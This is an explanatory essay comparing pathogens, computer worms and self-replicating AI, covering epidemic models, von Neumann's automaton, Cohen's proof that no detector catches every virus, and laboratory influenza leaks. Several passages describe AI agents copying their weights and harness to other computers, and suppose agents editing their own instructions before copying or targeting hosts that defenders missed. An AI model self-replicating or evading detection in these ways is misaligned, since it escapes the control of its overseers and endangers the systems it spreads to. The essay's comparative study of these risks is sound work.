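# Self-propagating hazards: what pathogens, computer worms and self-replicating AI have in common

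## The argument from self-propagation and the ideas it needs

A self-propagating hazard is a harmful thing that spreads because existing copies cause new ones, without a person having to act for each copy. Influenza spreads from host to host, and a computer worm (a program that copies itself over a network) spreads from machine to machine. In recent experiments, AI systems have also copied themselves. Epidemiologists study viruses, security engineers study worms and AI safety researchers study AI models, and for most purposes the three groups have little need of one another. But computer scientists took the words "virus" and "infection" from medicine, and people who worry about AI now cite pandemics and worms as precedents. How much these fields can usefully borrow from one another depends on whether the hazards form a natural kind (a grouping that reflects real structure in the world) or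 merely share one striking feature.

### Joy's argument

The case for treating self-propagating hazards as one class owes much to Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) set genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics apart from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century because engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots can replicate themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many."

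Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. Joy argued that a replicator (anything that passes its structure on to copies able to do the same) multiplies on its own, so a small group with the right knowledge and no factory might do enormous damage, and an accident might do as much as an attack. He feared an engineered plague, whether it came from an army, a terrorist or a mistake, and "gray goo", the name nanotechnology enthusiasts gave to runaway molecular machines that crowd out or consume the living world. He thought defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some lines of research altogether, and his model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for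 other countries.

These steps do not all rest on self-replication. Joy explained the American decision by saying that biological weapons take great effort to create the first time but are easy to duplicate afterwards, so rogue states and terrorists could get hold of them. People do this duplicating, by copying a weapon or a method. They can copy a nerve gas recipe just as easily, although nerve gas does not replicate itself. So the decision may well be a good precedent for nanotechnology or robotics, but the reason would be that the knowledge spreads easily, whether or not the product copies itself.

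Joy also considered replication on computer networks less dangerous than replication in the newer technologies. He had spent much of his career working on networks, where messages can multiply out of control, and he judged that at worst this disables a machine or brings down a network. The newer technologies worried him because they could both replicate and do damage in the physical world. His experience therefore counts against the idea that self-propagation alone makes a hazard grave. His judgment about computers, however, depended on how little of the physical world they ran in 2000.

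Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler answered the nanotechnology part of the argument in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). Joy had taken his picture of gray goo from Drexler's own book of the mid-1980s, *Engines of Creation*. Phoenix and Drexler replied that engineers can design the danger out. A highly productive factory made of nanoscale machinery can stay where its owners put it and run only on materials they supply. It does not need to evolve, and manufacturers can get its output without building small free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Phoenix and Drexler wanted such machines prohibited. They granted that somebody could build one, with great difficulty and for little reward, but considered military competition in nanotechnology the more serious problem.

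This is a good answer to the fear of an industrial accident. It also corrects Joy on an important point, because self-replication is a property of particular designs rather than of a whole field of technology. The answer is weaker for pathogens, which already replicate whatever engineers decide, and for software, which any computer copies in the ordinary course of its work. For deliberate misuse, Phoenix and Drexler fell back on prohibition, which is close to Joy's own conclusion.

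### What makes an analogy good

Joy's reasoning follows a schema that logic textbooks have long described. If one thing has a property and a second thing resembles it in some respect, then the second has the property too. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton starts from a 1936 statement of this schema and uses cases from the history of science to show that it permits far too many inferences. The dark plains of the Moon look like seas but hold no water. Whales resemble fish in many ways but have no gills. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light must too, but physicists largely abandoned that idea after Einstein.

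Philosophers have tried to repair the schema by adding conditions. Mary Hesse required a causal relation between the properties in the familiar system, which the reasoner then carries over to the unfamiliar one. Paul Bartha distinguished several kinds of relation and gave tests for each. Norton admires this work but thinks it cannot succeed as a general logic, because every added condition leaves some judgment to intuition and every new batch of cases calls for more conditions. In his own "material" theory, he gives up the search for a schema. An inference from one system to another is good when a particular fact about the two systems warrants it, and he calls this the fact of analogy. Such facts follow no template, so scientists have to find them, and anyone who doubts an analogy should investigate the fact behind it.

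The simplest of Norton's examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610 Galileo watched through his telescope as the line between the bright and dark parts of the waxing Moon advanced. Points of light appeared in the dark region ahead of the line, grew, and joined up with it. He observed that on Earth, the rising sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still in shadow. Norton locates the argument's force in a fact of analogy rather than in this resemblance. The fact is that the moving dark shapes on the Moon, like shadows on Earth, are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The bright points must therefore be high ground, and geometry gives their height. Some peaks lit up at more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the line, from which Galileo calculated a height of about four miles. The Earth hardly matters to the calculation, and a head turning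 in a room with one lantern would have served as well, since the tip of the nose catches the light first.

Galileo took a risk in accepting that shadows made the moving pattern on the Moon, because something else might have produced it. He suspected that a dense vapor covered the Moon, and he had to assume that it didn't bend the light enough to create false peaks. The example also explains why comparing the Moon with the Earth led to the right conclusion about lunar mountains but the wrong one about lunar "seas". The fact that light travels in straight lines has consequences for the height of the ground but not for the presence of water.

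Bartha (2020) took up the challenge in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, working from a 2018 draft of Norton's book. He agrees that no universal schema exists and that the theory handles Galileo well, but objects that it fits only some analogies. In many others, the fact of analogy is what the reasoner hopes to arrive at, so it cannot also be the starting point. A mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter may reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, before anyone has formulated the general theorem that covers both. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain why hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies by comparing it to a tuning fork or a vibrating string. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave this way, so they tested the hypothesis by looking for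 whole-number ratios between the frequencies. It failed, but Bartha thinks that it was worth testing and that Norton's theory cannot account for this. He proposes a weaker requirement, under which a conclusion deserves investigation if some of the factors that matter in the familiar case are present in the new one and none is known to be missing.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts most of this but denies that it counts against his theory. He set out to explain what justifies an analogical inference, and he leaves to Bartha the more ambitious project of explaining how scientists find good ones. On his account, an inference can be sound even if the scientist cannot state the fact of analogy or is unaware of it, but the fact must be true. The lines of hydrogen have a quantum-mechanical origin unrelated to the harmonics of a string, so the inference had no warrant, and Norton is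 content with a theory that implies this.

The verdict would have been little use to a physicist in 1871, who could not have known it, and on this point Bartha has the stronger argument. The two standards suit different occasions. Joy's essay was a warning, meant to prompt attention and research. Bartha's standard is enough for that, and Joy's comparison probably meets it. But if somebody proposed to stop a worm by protecting two thirds of the computers on a network, because that share would be enough against a certain virus, people would spend money and leave machines exposed because of the claim. Norton's standard is the right one in that case, and the person making the proposal should be able to name the fact that holds for both the virus and the worm and show that it does.

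### More than one copy from each copy

The obvious candidate for what these hazards have in common is that each copy can cause more than one further copy. Epidemiologists measure this with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes when every host is susceptible. A host can be a cell, an animal, a computer or an AI agent, as long as the hazard uses the host's resources to make copies.

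Two simple models show what follows from R0. In the SIR model, hosts go from susceptible to infected to recovered, and recovered hosts stay immune. In the SIS model, hosts become susceptible again as soon as they recover. If a computer's owner removes a worm without closing the security hole that let it in, the computer behaves like an SIS host. Closing the hole makes the computer immune to that worm, like a recovered host in the SIR model.

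Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, writes the SIR model as three equations. Let s, i and r be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered. An infected host makes contacts close enough to infect at a rate λ, and recovers at a rate γ, so that an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The prime mark stands for a rate of change:

s′ = −λsi

i′ = λsi − γi

r′ = γi

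New infections depend on the product of s and i because each one needs a meeting between a susceptible host and an infected one. The second equation is the same as i′ = (λs − γ)i, so infections increase as long as λs is larger than γ. At the beginning, nearly every host is susceptible, so s is close to 1, and the infection spreads if λ/γ is above 1 and dwindles if it is below 1. That ratio is R0, and the epidemic threshold is R0 = 1.

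In a population of 9,000 hosts with an R0 of 3 and infections that last five days on average, γ is 0.2 per day and λ is 0.6 per day. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of λ − γ, or 0.4 per day, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.4, about 1.7 days. If infections lasted five minutes with the same R0, the doubling time would be about 1.7 minutes. R0 measures how many copies each copy makes but not how quickly, so anyone who wants to know how long defenders have to react also needs to measure the speed of spread.

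The growth slows as susceptible hosts run out. In the SIR model, infections peak when the susceptible share has dropped to 1/R0, here one third, and then decline. Hosts still infected at the peak go on to infect others, so the total ends well above two thirds. Britton derives an equation for the share z that ever becomes infected, 1 − z = e^(−R0·z), in which the share that escapes equals the probability that a host avoids infection by all those who were infected. With R0 at 3, z is about 94 percent, or some 8,460 of the 9,000 hosts. In the SIS model, hosts become susceptible again after infection, and the infection persists at the level where each case causes one new case on average. At that level one third of hosts are susceptible, so about 6,000 are infected at any moment.

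Immunity also lowers the average number of new infections each infection causes. If a share v of hosts is immune before the hazard arrives, that number is (1 − v) × R0, which is no more than 1 once v reaches 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 3, that threshold is two thirds. In a population of 9,000 hosts, 6,000 immune hosts are therefore enough to protect the other 3,000 from a major outbreak, even though those 3,000 are not immune themselves.

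A single introduction is still a gamble when R0 is above 1, because the first few infected hosts may happen to recover before they pass anything on. The chance is easy to work out in the example. For one infected host, the next event is a transmission (rate 0.6) or a recovery (rate 0.2), so it is a transmission three times in four. Let q be the chance that the whole line of infections from this host eventually dies out. Either the host recovers first, or it infects another and both lines then have to die out separately:

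q = 1/4 + (3/4)q²

The solutions are 1/3 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability that a single introduction dies out. In general, this probability is 1/R0. Five independent introductions would all die out only once in 243 times. Britton checked the theory against 10,000 simulated epidemics among 1,000 hosts with an R0 of 1.5. The theory predicts that two thirds will die out early, and 67.8 percent did. The rest clustered around 583 infections, with very few outbreaks of intermediate size.

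*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) reports that modelers used this formula during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 to estimate the chance of sustained transmission if the virus reached Nigeria, and again early in the COVID-19 pandemic for countries outside China. The value 1/R0 holds when a host is equally likely to recover at any moment, however long it has been infected. If every infection lasted exactly five days, with the same R0 of 3, the chance that a single introduction dies out would be about 6 percent instead of 33. Large differences in how many others each host infects raise that chance. Contact tracing for a number of human diseases has found that a few people cause a large share of all infections. In such cases most introductions die out, and the ones that succeed spread explosively.

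The candidate fact therefore supports fewer conclusions than it first seems to. If we know only that each copy of two hazards can cause more than one further copy, we can infer that both can grow exponentially from a small start, that some introductions of either will fail by chance, and that cutting transmission far enough will end an outbreak. The figure of two thirds also requires hosts that mix roughly at random in a population without much structure. On a network where a few computers have very many links, the threshold can be far lower or disappear. Norton discusses a useful comparison from engineering, the Reynolds analogy between how a moving fluid loses momentum to the wall of a pipe and how it loses heat. Engineers write the analogy as an equation, which measurements have shown to hold approximately for gases in turbulent flow and to fail for liquids. The epidemic equations likewise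 need to be checked against measurements of the particular worm.

How bad an outbreak is depends only partly on R0. In the SIR model, a higher R0 means that a larger share of hosts ends up infected, but R0 doesn't measure how much harm each infection does. Thompson and his co-authors distinguish a major epidemic, which gets past the early phase when it could die out by chance, from a severe one, in which cases exceed what the authorities can handle. The two often coincide, but which outbreaks count as severe depends on whether the limit is hospital beds at one time, the total stock of treatments or the length of the emergency. They give the example of the English village of Eyam, where plague killed perhaps 250 of 350 people in 1665–1666, although later models suggest that no more than about 30 were ill at once. Some harm to the host can be assumed for the diseases they had in mind, but not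 for pathogens, worms and AI systems in general, and Joy's remark about computer networks shows how much the harm can vary.

### Three senses of "without human intent"

Writers often say that these hazards spread without human intent. The phrase "without human intent" can mean three things, and examples in Joy's essay illustrate the differences.

It can mean that no person triggers each copy. This is part of what self-propagation is, and it is true even of a plague that a terrorist releases on purpose, since the terrorist has nothing more to do after the release. It can also mean that no person wanted the spread that occurred, though somebody may have wanted a program to spread a little and misjudged how far it would go. This is true of gray goo from a laboratory accident but not of the terrorist's plague. A third meaning is that the hazard itself has no goals, as with a virus or gray goo.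 But Joy also mentions the robots of science fiction that replicate or mutate to escape the ethical limits their makers put on them. Nobody orders each of those copies or wanted them, but the robots have a goal. Such a machine is a goal-directed hazard, one that chooses among actions by their expected effect on an outcome and so can respond to a defender's plans.

Whether people intended a hazard to spread matters for blame and prevention. Criminal penalties and treaties can deter people who want to spread a hazard, but they do much less to prevent a laboratory leak. Intent does not change the equations. With the same λ and γ, an accident and an attack that each begin with one infected host have the same doubling time and the same immune share. If the hazard itself has goals, however, the equations may not hold, because both models treat λ and γ as constants that do not depend on the defenders'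 plans. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but it does so without foresight and over many generations. A hazard with goals might learn of the vaccination campaign in advance and go first to the hosts that the campaign had missed.

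## Replicators from von Neumann to Dawkins and after

The epidemic equations give the rate at which new infections appear, but not how one copy produces another. That process determines whether a hazard can change as it spreads and where defenders can interrupt it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out its general logic before biologists knew the structure of DNA. His work appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which contains lectures he gave in 1949 and a later manuscript. Arthur Burks edited and completed the material and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

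### Von Neumann's automaton

Von Neumann began with two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, since it must somehow contain a full description of the part as well as the equipment for making it, so machines that build machines should get simpler with every generation. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have grown more complicated through evolution. To see whether a machine could in principle do the same, he imagined an automaton in a container, picking up and assembling simple parts that float about in unlimited supply. There are a dozen or so kinds of part, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld and cut.

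The automaton has three working units and carries a coded description, which is a chain of girders whose side pieces stand for ones and zeros, like the holes in a punched tape. The description of a machine X is written φ(X).

- The constructor, A, builds X when it has φ(X), and uses up the description as it works.
- The copier, B, turns any description into two identical ones.
- The controller, C, starts A and B in the right order, attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.

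Suppose that the automaton holds φ(X). C starts B, which leaves two copies of φ(X). C then starts A, which uses up one of them to build X. Finally, C attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. But X can be any machine, including the automaton itself. With A + B + C in place of X, the process becomes:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The automaton has reproduced, although none of its three units can do so alone. The argument isn't circular, because each unit was fully designed before X was specified.

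Von Neumann's editor, Burks, notes that in this version the parent gives away its last description and becomes sterile, so there is never more than one fertile automaton. If B makes three copies of the description instead of two, the parent keeps one and the number of fertile automata doubles every round. The two-copy design in effect has an R0 of exactly 1, so a machine can reproduce itself perfectly without exponential growth.

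The automaton uses its description twice. The constructor, A, follows it as instructions, and the copier, B, copies it without interpreting it. With A alone, the parent's description would have to include a description of itself for the offspring, which would have to include another, without end. Von Neumann met the same obstacle as a problem of size in his later model, a grid of cells, where a machine's description takes up more than twice as many cells as the machine and so cannot fit inside it. B solves the problem because a copier of fixed size can copy a description of any length.

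A copier that inspected the automaton directly, part by part, without a description would not be enough either. To inspect a part, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the reaction, and a working machine may react in ways that alter parts the copier has not yet inspected. A description does not change while the copier reads it. Von Neumann also suspected that a machine that could work out its own full description by examining itself would run into logical paradoxes.

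The double use of the description also determines which changes the offspring inherit. Suppose the machine has another unit, D, which is included in the description but plays no part in reproduction. If a girder in D bends, the offspring still gets a straight one, because A builds it from the description. But if an accident alters the part of the description that specifies D, A builds a different unit, D′, and B copies the altered description, so all later generations have D′ too. An accident to the part that specifies A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. Von Neumann proposed defining self-reproduction to include the ability to pass on mutations. This excludes growing crystals, which make more of themselves but aren't generally considered self-reproducing.

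In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared the description to a gene and B's copying of it to the duplication of genetic material. He noted that the comparison is inexact because a gene probably gives only general cues for building an organism, while his automaton needs a complete plan.

### Dawkins and Hull

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins came to replicators through a dispute over what natural selection acts on. He introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene", and in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three basic properties. Longevity is how long a type lasts through its copies, since no single DNA molecule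 lasts long. Fecundity is how many copies it produces, and comes closest to what R0 measures. Fidelity is how accurate the copies are, and has no counterpart in the simple epidemic models, which treat every infection as the same.

Dawkins also drew two distinctions, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) illustrate with DNA in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, as a gene does when it affects the body, while a passive one, such as a stretch of DNA that the cell never transcribes, does not. A germ-line replicator can be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, while a dead-end replicator's line must stop. The immune system contains both kinds. People can pass on the genes for building it, but when certain immune cells mutate and multiply to fight an infection, their altered genes die with the body.

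Dawkins's active replicators include things that do not propagate themselves. A popular program is an active replicator because its usefulness affects how many people copy it, but each copy requires a person to act. Dawkins's class is therefore much wider than the class of self-propagating hazards, and a result about replicators in general need not apply to epidemics.

The word "replicator" can also suggest that a thing copies itself. The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that genes cannot make themselves and are made by a complex machinery of proteins, which uses existing genes as models. In *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts the point and remarks that "replicatee" would often be a better word. He defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X helped to cause Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity.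 A photocopy is therefore a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does the copying.

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles that biologists had treated as one when arguing over the "unit of selection". A replicator passes on its structure largely intact. An interactor acts as a single unit in its environment, and its success or failure makes some replicators more common than others. When dark moths survive better than pale ones on sooty trees, the moths are the interactors and their genes are the replicators.

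Hull allowed one thing to play both roles, as when a bacterium divides into two similar bacteria. Dawkins counted only the bacterium's genome as a replicator, partly because an organism cannot in general pass on changes to its body, as the bent girder in von Neumann's automaton illustrates. Under Godfrey-Smith's definition, however, the whole bacterium is a replicator, as Hull held, because the parent is responsible for its offspring's resemblance to it even if some injuries are not inherited.

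### How much heredity evolution needs

A replicator can copy itself faithfully and still have little capacity to evolve. The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished limited heredity, in which a replicator can take only a few forms, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible forms far outnumber the individuals that could ever exist. *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1997) argues that life depends on unlimited heredity. Any coded description of reasonable length has this property. For example, a chain of only 100 ones and zeros can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. Influenza genomes, computer worms and AI models all have unlimited heredity by this standard, but we cannot tell from the number of possible forms how many of them work or how often copying produces a new one.

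The two biologists' basic definition fits software less well. In their 1995 book, a replicator is something that can arise only if a structure of the same kind already exists nearby. Godfrey-Smith objects that this includes too much, because a cell needs certain enzymes to make more of those enzymes, and that it also excludes anything that could be produced in another way. The second objection is decisive here, because a programmer can write a worm from scratch and a laboratory can build an influenza virus from its genetic sequence, yet both the worm and the virus go on to replicate.

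Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection does not require replicators, which Dawkins and Hull tended to treat as essential. He starts from conditions that Lewontin set out in 1970, under which nothing has to pass on its structure intact. Individuals must vary, some variants must leave more offspring, and offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble others in the population.

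Suppose the plants in a field average 100 centimeters in height, only a group averaging 120 centimeters reproduces, and the offspring keep on average half of their parents' 20-centimeter advantage. The next generation averages 110 centimeters, though no plant is a copy of either parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithful replication as the special case in which offspring keep the whole advantage, apart from environmental effects.

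Real plants have genes, so this example shows only that we can describe selection without mentioning them. Godfrey-Smith needs cases in which no underlying replicator exists, and he finds the most plausible ones in culture. A young bird hears a song, forms a pattern in its brain and later sings a similar song, which other birds learn. We can still treat the song as a replicator that alternates between two physical forms. But as the path from one generation to the next becomes more complicated, it gets harder to identify any structure responsible for the resemblance, even when the resemblance remains.

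He presents this part of the argument cautiously, and it does not diminish the importance of genes on Earth. But it matters for a hazard made of words. If AI agents pass on a harmful instruction in their own phrasing, no exact text survives, yet versions that agents are more likely to repeat can still become more common. Searching for exact copies would miss them.

### Cohen's computer virus

Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), the printed version of a 1984 paper, defines a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, which may have "evolved". A program that only travels across a network does not meet this definition, so many worms are not viruses in Cohen's sense. The definition also does not require harm. One of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission and compresses the programs it infects to save disk space.

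Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Suppose that somebody has written a detector, D, which examines any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus. A virus writer can then build D into a new program, V, that works as follows:

1. V runs D on V's own code.
2. If D reports a virus, V infects nothing.
3. If D reports no virus, V infects another program.

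V infects something if D reports "no virus" and nothing if D reports "virus", so either report is wrong, and no detector D can be right about every program. V needs access to its own code to run D on itself, and von Neumann's automaton had already shown that a machine can contain a description of itself without contradiction.

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be caught. His sample virus puts the line "1234567" at the start of each file it infects, so a computer can block it by refusing to run files that begin with that line. If the virus writer then changes the line, the defender can update the test to match. Defenders who accept some false alarms and some missed viruses can still detect many viruses.

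The argument also has little to do with replication. If V deletes a file instead of infecting a program, the same steps prove that no detector can recognize every program that deletes files. The argument requires a hazard that can run the detector and act on the result. Worms and the software of an AI agent can do this. An influenza virus cannot run a laboratory test on itself, so the proof does not rule out a perfect influenza test. Cohen also proposed using the mathematics of infectious disease to study how computer viruses spread, and that proposal does rely on replication.

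### An influenza virus, a worm and an AI agent

To replicate, an AI agent mainly needs to copy its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A working agent also needs a harness, the ordinary software that lets the model use tools. In experiments, some agents have copied both to another computer. The table compares such an agent with an influenza virus and a typical computer worm.

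| | Influenza virus | Worm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Eight strands of RNA | The program's code | The weights, the harness and any saved instructions |
| What does the copying | The virus's own polymerase, an enzyme | Operating systems and network hardware, on the worm's commands | Operating systems and network hardware, on the agent's commands |
| What the host supplies | Raw materials, energy and the ribosomes that make viral proteins | A processor, memory, a network connection and usually a security flaw | Storage, network access and enough computing power to run the model |
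| Whether variations are inherited | Yes, and copying errors are common | Yes, but accidental changes are rare | Yes, if the change is in the copied files |

Pathogens, computer worms and self-replicating AI are all replicators by Godfrey-Smith's definition, but they carry different parts of von Neumann's automaton. The influenza virus carries its description, the RNA, and a copier, the polymerase. It has no constructor, so the cell's ribosomes do most of the construction. A worm carries a description and a controller, and relies on the computer for the rest. Its description needs little construction because, as Cohen stressed, data and programs are not fundamentally different. The same code is data when one computer sends it and a program when the next one runs it. An AI agent copies itself in much the same way, with the model as its controller. It can copy its weights without understanding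 them, just as von Neumann's copier, B, copies a description without interpreting it.

Defenders' options depend partly on whether a replicator has its own copying machinery. Some influenza drugs block the viral polymerase, which human cells do not have. A worm has no copier of its own and uses the functions that every program uses to move data, so disabling them would also disable the computer. Defenders therefore have to restrict which programs may use those functions, or close the flaw that lets the worm in. The same is true of an AI agent that copies its own files, although fewer computers are powerful enough to host it.

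The three also differ in how variation arises. The influenza polymerase does not correct its mistakes, so new variants appear constantly, and two viruses in one cell can exchange whole strands. Networks check data for errors and discard what is damaged, so a worm's copies are nearly always identical unless a person edits the code or its author designed it to change. Cohen described a virus designed to change by inserting random statements among its own instructions each time it copies itself, and later copies inherit these insertions. The insertions do not alter what the virus does, but they can help it evade a detector that looks for a fixed text.

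An AI agent's copies inherit what it learned during a task only if the agent saves it in a file and transfers that file too. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in building an automaton that rewrites its own description in response to its experience, so that its offspring inherit the results, though he thought a real theory of evolution would take much more work. An agent that edited its instructions or retrained its weights before copying them would be doing the same, and it could choose the changes for their expected effect, whereas mutations in influenza occur whether or not they help the virus.

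## Laboratory pathogens: influenza in 1977 and 2011, and mirror bacteria

Influenza accumulates copying errors at a roughly steady rate as it circulates. If a strain reappears after decades with few new errors, it probably wasn't circulating in between. In 1977 this reasoning led virologists to suspect that a worldwide epidemic had started in a laboratory.

### The return of H1N1

H1N1, a subtype of influenza A, disappeared from humans in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared almost simultaneously in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin in northern China, then spread worldwide. It became known as the "Russian flu" because the Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO). It killed fewer than 5 people in 100,000, slightly less than seasonal influenza. It mainly affected people aged 26 or younger, since most older people still had some immunity from exposure to similar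 viruses before 1957.

Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared the 1977 virus with strains that laboratories had collected between 1948 and 1951. In the virus's main surface protein, only four of 566 amino acids differed. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) likewise found that the virus lacked the changes that decades of evolution would have produced. Some researchers had suggested that it survived in natural ice, or in an animal reservoir where it somehow stopped changing. In 2006 one group reported finding the virus in meltwater from Siberian lakes, but critics showed that this sample was a laboratory strain. The virus was most likely stored in a freezer for those decades until somebody thawed it.

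Rozo and Gronvall considered three ways the virus could then have reached the public, and thought one of them, deliberate release, unlikely. The Soviet Union did have a large biological weapons program, and the virus affected people of military age. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76 percent, fell ill within nine days. But investigators documented outbreaks at military academies better than those at other colleges, and the Soviet program tended to use influenza work as a cover for research on plague and other diseases.

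Critics of risky research have most often cited a single laboratory accident as the cause of the 1977 epidemic. The WHO ruled this out at the time because Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Their statements are weak evidence, since a laboratory that had caused the epidemic would have had good reason to say the same. A better objection to the single-accident explanation is that nearly identical viruses appeared in three places at once.

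Rozo and Gronvall favored a vaccine trial as the source of the 1977 virus. Almost 40,000 Soviet children took part in trials of live, weakened influenza vaccines between 1962 and 1973, Chinese scientists ran similar trials, and a factory in Odessa was producing a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as viruses weakened for vaccines typically do. Events in 1976 also provided a motive for a trial. A swine H1N1 virus infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, and the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a WHO meeting that April urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because the vaccine virus might spread.

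The most specific evidence, though also the least documented, is a remark by the Chinese virologist C. M. Chu. He told a colleague, Peter Palese, that the epidemic came from vaccine trials in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1. Palese later published the remark.

Furmanski replied in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards* that it hardly matters which laboratory was responsible, because researchers who make viruses more transmissible hope to help vaccine makers prepare, so the new strains would end up in vaccine laboratories too. Rozo and Gronvall answered in *Reply to “The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards”* that giving a virus to thousands of soldiers is quite different from a single laboratory escape, because it gives the epidemic a head start.

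The mathematics of early extinction supports them on this point. With an R0 of 1.5, most single introductions die out, but the chance that ten independent introductions all die out is less than 2 percent, and with thousands it is negligible. The 1977 epidemic therefore can't be used to estimate how often one infected laboratory worker would start a pandemic. Furmanski is still right that research strains can leave containment through work that follows the research, including work in which doctors deliberately give people a virus.

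Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a laboratory leak. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treat the 1977 influenza outbreak as one. They count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community. That share is surely too high for leaks in general, since a leak that infects nobody outside is less likely to be reported. Their cases include the Cutter incident of 1955, in which a Californian manufacturer sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus. A definition that broad would also count a failed vaccine trial as a leak.

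In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. According to Soviet figures, 66 of the 96 people who fell ill died, a far higher share than in the influenza of 1977. Yet most of the victims lived or worked within four kilometers of the plant. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but hardly ever pass from one person to another, so their R0 among people is close to zero. Self-propagation explains how far the 1977 virus traveled, but it has little to do with how ill the virus made each person.

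### The ferret experiments of 2011

Two laboratories set out to learn whether H5N1, an avian influenza, could become contagious among mammals. The virus had by then killed about 60 percent of the people with confirmed infections, but people generally caught it from birds and rarely from one another. Ron Fouchier led one laboratory, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes their purpose as finding genetic markers that public health agencies could look for in wild viruses. Both laboratories used ferrets, a standard model for influenza transmission in humans, and both produced viruses that spread through the air from ferret to ferret.

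Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the papers. Early in 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months. The papers were published that year, and research of this kind became known as "gain-of-function", a loose term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability.

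The board feared that somebody might use the published details to make a weapon. Like Joy's worry about easily duplicated weapons, this is a fear that people will copy a method. The fear of an accident is different, because one infected worker could start an outbreak if the virus then spread from person to person.

Supporters of the experiments said they had proved that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which some experts had doubted. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) questioned the practical value of this finding. Governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic, and a genetic change that matters in one strain may do nothing in another. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that funders should compare the experiments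 with other uses of the same money, such as better surveillance or vaccines.

### What biosafety levels assume

Laboratories match their precautions to the agent using four biosafety levels (BSLs). BSL-1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and BSL-2 is for agents of moderate hazard. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, usually ones without a vaccine or treatment. In an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, staff handle viruses in open-fronted cabinets that draw air inward. Fouchier's laboratory went further, using airtight cabinets with built-in gloves and filtered exhaust air. Its staff were also vaccinated and worked in pairs when handling animals.

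The system assumes that people know what an agent can do before they choose the level, which is difficult when the experiment is meant to find that out. It also assumes that the agent can leave only by physical routes, such as air, waste, a worker's body or a sample, and that staff know what each sample contains. The last assumption proved wrong several times in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Staff moved anthrax and Ebola samples out of containment, believing they were harmless, and sent out a flu sample without knowing that it contained H5N1.

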